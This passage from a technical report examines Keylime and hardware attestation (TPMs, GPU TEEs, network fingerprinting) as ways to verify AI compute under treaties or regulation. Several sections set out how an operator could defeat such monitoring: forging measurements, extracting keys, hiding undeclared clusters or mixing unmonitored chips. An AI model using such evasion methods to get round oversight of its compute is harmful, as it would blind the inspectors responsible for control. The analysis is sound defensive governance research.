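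IBM still planned to extend Keylime quickly to its entire cloud fleet, and later to turn on IMA and add a full auditing system. IBM researchers later published work on auditing. Keylime's *Additional Reading* lists an article about durable attestation by Almasi and four others on IBM Research's website. The 2021 announcement does not give the number of servers Keylime was checking, the number that had failed, or the reasons for the failures.

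IBM thus started with measured boot and left IMA for later, even though the 2019 tests had found that IMA caused no noticeable slowdown. Peters and Almasi do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that IMA policies are harder to maintain. A cloud provider controls its own firmware and kernels and changes them on a schedule, whereas the files on a running server change more often and in many more combinations.

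Linux vendors have made Keylime easier to install. Red Hat includes it in its enterprise system, and SUSE (2025) publishes a guide for SUSE Linux Micro, a small operating system for running containers. In SUSE's set-up, the agent runs on the machine being checked, and the other Keylime software runs in Podman containers. The guide also covers IMA. The related openSUSE project has a separate package for the push-mode agent. *Update vendored crates* (Planas Dominguez) lists this package among the changes to the agent's software.

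A vendor that packages software expects some demand and is prepared to distribute updates, but packaging does not show how many customers use the software or how carefully they set it up. For example, an administrator called hectorproko published a walkthrough for trying out Keylime that turns off the requirement for a TPM manufacturer's certificate, because the demonstration uses a software TPM. That is sensible in a test, but an administrator who did the same on a production server would need another way to confirm that the TPM is genuine.

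Keylime was in the CNCF's Sandbox when IBM announced its deployment. The Sandbox is the lowest of the foundation's three levels and is meant for early-stage projects, so admission does not certify that a project is secure or reliable. IBM's decision to use Keylime for compliance is better evidence that it works in production, at least for measured boot.

Anyone who acts on Keylime's alarms also needs to know how many are false. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 servers, intruders break into five in a month, and badly timed updates make one healthy server in a thousand fail attestation. Even if Keylime catches all five intrusions, about 100 of its 105 alarms are false. An administrator can check each failure against the update records, but an outside inspector might have to rely on the operator's explanation that an update caused it. A short benchmark cannot measure the false-alarm rate,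 because the rate depends on how well each operator keeps its policies up to date. Measuring it would take months of records from a working fleet, including the cause of each failure.

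## Proposals to use attestation to verify AI computing

Most proposals for verifying AI computing call for remote attestation without naming Keylime. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), for instance, discusses TPMs and TEEs as ways to check the environment of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. It adds that an overseer must also know the agent's capabilities, which verifying the hardware does not reveal.

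### Tying AI records to a machine's state

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes that the TPM sign the outcome of each action an AI agent takes, together with the state of the machine. An agent's software can sign a log of each action, the person who authorised it and the outcome, but it can still produce a flawless log if the operator has secretly swapped in a different model. Sokolov calls Keylime "the closest existing system".

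A quote has a field for data from outside the TPM, usually the verifier's random number. Sokolov filled this field with a value computed from the random number and a hash of the recorded outcome, and extended a PCR with a stand-in for the model's hash. An unaltered machine passed. When Sokolov changed the stand-in, the signature stayed valid but the PCR no longer matched the reference. An old quote failed the freshness check, as did a genuine quote paired with a forged outcome.

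The test ran on one workstation with a software TPM, an invented agent record and a minimal substitute for a verifier. It shows that the protocol works, but not that it would resist a dishonest operator. Even a real TPM signs whatever outside data a sufficiently privileged program gives it. The scheme therefore depends on approved software to control access to the TPM and measure the real model file accurately.

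AICert, which Mithril Security built with the non-profit Future of Life Institute, applies a similar idea to training. It uses a TPM to sign a record that binds the inputs of a training run to the model weights that the run produced. A customer could use the record to check where a model came from. But the developer chooses which runs to certify, so AICert cannot reveal uncertified runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls such records workload certificates and suggests ways to reveal omissions. Each AI chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the operator cannot alter, so an inspector would notice if one were missing. Certificates could also state how much computing each job used, and the inspector could compare the total with the data centre's known capacity. Both methods need system software on the chips that the operator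 cannot switch off.

### What a server's TPM can verify

Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their large AI clusters (those with thousands of AI chips) and what they use them for. The inspecting party would then need to verify that the declarations are accurate, that the declared models and data have the required properties, that declared clusters do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. This table's assessment of server attestation is inferred from how Keylime works and is not their finding.

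| Subgoal | What a server's TPM can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate declarations | Evidence that the server booted approved software and loaded no unlisted programs | Which data the software processed and which model it produced |
| Required properties | Evidence that the server had the approved testing software | Whether the test ran on the right model, and its result |
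| No undeclared use of declared clusters | An alarm when an unlisted program starts on an enrolled server | Undeclared jobs that use approved programs, and the number of operations |
| No undeclared clusters | Nothing | Any machine that never enrols |

A program has the same hash in a declared run and a secret one, so a server's TPM alone cannot count operations or identify a training run. It also cannot reveal a machine that the operator has left out. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will target the verification subgoal with the weakest checks, so better attestation of known servers adds little if an operator can easily hide a second data centre. They suggest looking for hidden clusters by tracking samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, and by using whistleblowers and national intelligence.

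### What accelerators and TEEs add

Most AI computing happens on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. IMA on the server logs the files programs open, but not the calculations they send to a GPU. Some GPUs can now produce their own attestation evidence. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public review draft from two companies and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sets out what such evidence should contain. A GPU's report gives its model, firmware and driver versions, and whether it encrypts its memory. The report's signature relies on a key from the GPU's manufacturer, separate from the key for the server's main processor.

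The draft calls for a report from every GPU, and the whole machine fails attestation if any GPU does. The GPU's random number must also derive from the same inputs as the main processor's, which stops an operator from replaying a report from another device. This part of the draft is guidance rather than a firm requirement, because manufacturers' designs are still changing.

The draft also covers two things that Keylime handles poorly. It calls for checks of important structures in the kernel's memory, every 60 seconds by default, although the basic version misses some ways of diverting a kernel function. It also proposes a quicker way to check model weights, which can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at boot. The operator encrypts the stored weights with a method that detects changes at decryption, and the software records a digest as evidence. That could help show which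 model a server loaded, but not what the server then did with it.

A TEE also keeps data confidential, so an inspecting party could test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute tried confidential safety evaluations of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Such tests verify a model's properties more directly than a list of the files on a server does.

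A report from one TEE doesn't cover the rest of the machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a hypervisor could start a second protected virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and the operator diverted 1% of them, those 100 GPUs would perform 10^24 operations in about 116 days. The strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, is 10^24 operations. With 100,000 GPUs, the same 1% would reach it in less than 12 days.

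Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that confidential computing was less mature on GPUs than on ordinary processors, though companies such as Apple and Google were already building private AI services on TEEs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated remote attestation as near-term where it builds on these commercial products, but judged that it still needs research and development for use against a state with physical access to the chips.

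Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together. Ansari, citing an earlier design study, wrote in April that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. A May draft by Spina and colleagues covers servers with eight attested GPUs, but the GPUs' separate attestation reports do not show which other machines took part in a job.

Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could evade monitoring by mixing compliant chips with chips that lack the monitoring software. The unmonitored chips could exchange data without logging it, or a malicious processor could send unlogged instructions to a compliant chip. As a defence, each chip could require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them, or the main processor could list every chip in the cluster in its own certificate. Encrypted connections could then prevent the operator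 from substituting a chip partway through the job. Keylime keeps a separate record for each server and has no equivalent record of the whole cluster.

### The load on an inspecting party

A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, eight in each server, would have 12,500 servers. At 2,500 quotes per second, the best rate in the 2016 tests, checking every server once would take 5 seconds. Slow TPMs and long file logs would lengthen this, but the inspecting party could add more verifiers.

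Reports from the accelerators would add to the verifiers' load. At the MITRE draft's default interval of 60 seconds, 100,000 accelerators would send about 1,700 reports per second, and the servers would send about 210 more. A small group of verifiers could probably keep up if checking a GPU report takes about as long as checking a TPM quote.

False alarms would be harder to manage. If each server raised one per year, the inspecting party would receive about 34 a day, or about 308 if each accelerator also raised one. These rates are assumptions, but even one false alarm per machine per year would give an operator many false alarms among which to hide a real failure.

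*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, explains how difficulty in telling malfunctions from violations could undermine a treaty. The risk of detection no longer deters operators if they can pass off violations as malfunctions, but the agreement soon collapses if the inspecting party treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting party could first request an explanation, then investigate more closely, and in serious cases demand a temporary pause of the cluster.

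### When the operator is the adversary

All of these figures depend on the evidence being genuine. Keylime's threat model excludes attackers who tamper with the TPM or the first firmware to run, but an operator owns both and can tamper with them in private. The operator also chooses the software and may run the verifier. Plans for securing AI data centres usually aim to protect the operator from outsiders instead. For example, Security Level 5, which the research organisation RAND described in 2024, is meant to defend an AI developer against the most capable state hackers.

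An operator could falsify Keylime's evidence by installing firmware that reports false hashes to the TPM or, if the TPM is a separate chip, by sending it false hashes through the wires on the mainboard. If the operator extracted the attestation key, they could use ordinary software to sign any quote. An operator who runs the verifier doesn't need any of these attacks, because they can report that every machine passed.

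Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 case of key extraction, in which a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel TPM despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws, but a treaty partner would have to worry about those known only to the operator's government.

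Attestation also relies on the manufacturer to certify keys only for real chips. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a hardware key for a TEE can produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist. The same is true of TPMs, so a government that could compel a domestic manufacturer to certify false keys could enrol servers that exist only in software.

### How far safeguards can help

The inspecting party can run its own verifier so that the operator cannot fabricate a passing result. It would then receive file logs that may reveal much about the operator's software. It would also need a lasting connection to the data centre because, as Sasaki and colleagues observe, verification with Keylime relies on continuous online monitoring. An operator who keeps sensitive machines off the internet might refuse this connection. Spina and colleagues evaluate the evidence inside or next to the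 TEE and publish only a signed verdict, so the raw evidence is not sent out. That protects the operator's secrets, but the inspecting party must trust the TEE and the code that evaluates the evidence.

The two sides also need to agree on which hashes are acceptable. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could simulate a compliant start-up together in a protected environment, so that the inspecting party obtains the hashes without seeing the operator's code. The MITRE draft uses separate signing keys so that a cloud customer cannot override the platform vendor's reference values. An inspecting party could hold a similar key and sign the list of acceptable hashes for a monitored cluster.

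Agreeing on a program's hash is of little use unless the inspecting party knows what the program does. Ideally, an auditor would rebuild the program from its source code and get the same hash, but Gloria Z reports that few programs allow this yet. AI developers also change their software often, so the inspecting party would have to approve each new version or accept a gap in verification.

Inspectors could also recheck retained evidence, as in Keylime's durable attestation. Cankaya sees an advantage in checking later, since a cheater has to anticipate the methods that future inspectors will use. But storing false measurements does not make them accurate. The archive also needs a rule for missing reports. The MITRE draft recommends treating a machine as failed if it sends no report for twice the reporting interval, so a server that reports every minute would be treated as failed after two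 minutes without a report.

Tamper-evident enclosures and site inspections do more against false measurements, because they deal with the operator's physical access. Inspectors could record which TPM is in which server, seal the enclosures and return to check a random sample. If an operator has tampered with a fraction p of the servers, k random checks find at least one with a probability of about

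1 − (1 − p)^k

If the operator has tampered with 1% of the 12,500 servers, 300 checks give the inspectors about a 95% chance of selecting at least one tampered server, though they must still recognise the tampering. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot run continuously. Attestation could cover the time between visits if the seals hold.

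### Must both sides trust the same chip?

Ansari and Cankaya disagree about how much to build on trusted hardware. Ansari argues that governance chips should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave detectable traces if a state attacks them, but do not have to be tamper-proof. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for evidence of violations but cannot physically prevent them. Ansari reasons that a state laboratory can alter the circuits of one chip, but that altering thousands would be implausibly expensive.

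Cankaya considers it a mistake to look for complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have altered the chemical make-up of a chip's transistors to create a backdoor that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have worked for three decades on mutually trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

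Cankaya's argument is stronger when the setting is a treaty between rivals. A backdoor added at the factory can be in every chip of a production run and leaves no broken seal, and Ansari accepts that this is the more serious threat from states. Ansari's standard seems sufficient for a domestic regulator, who mainly faces companies and can prosecute them. Keylime also fits domestic regulation better, since a regulator can usually rely on the TPM's manufacturer not to conspire with the company under inspection.

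*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that monitors a cluster from outside. Devices on the cluster's external network links hash all data going in and out, and the inspecting party receives only the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which copies the light in a fibre, lets the operator confirm that nothing else is being sent. The inspecting party can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which a secure facility examines without revealing it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

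This design checks declarations and looks for undeclared use of a known cluster, without relying on a TPM. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret job out through the monitored links, but it does not directly prevent the job from running. It needs guards or sensors to ensure that no other link exists, and it cannot find hidden clusters. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. By comparison, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own computing, and another four years before enough data centres have them.

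However, the network design leaves a difficult step for later. To test a declaration, the secure facility has to rerun the operator's computation and compare the result with the recorded data. AI calculations can differ slightly between runs, and an operator could use that variation to hide information in the output.
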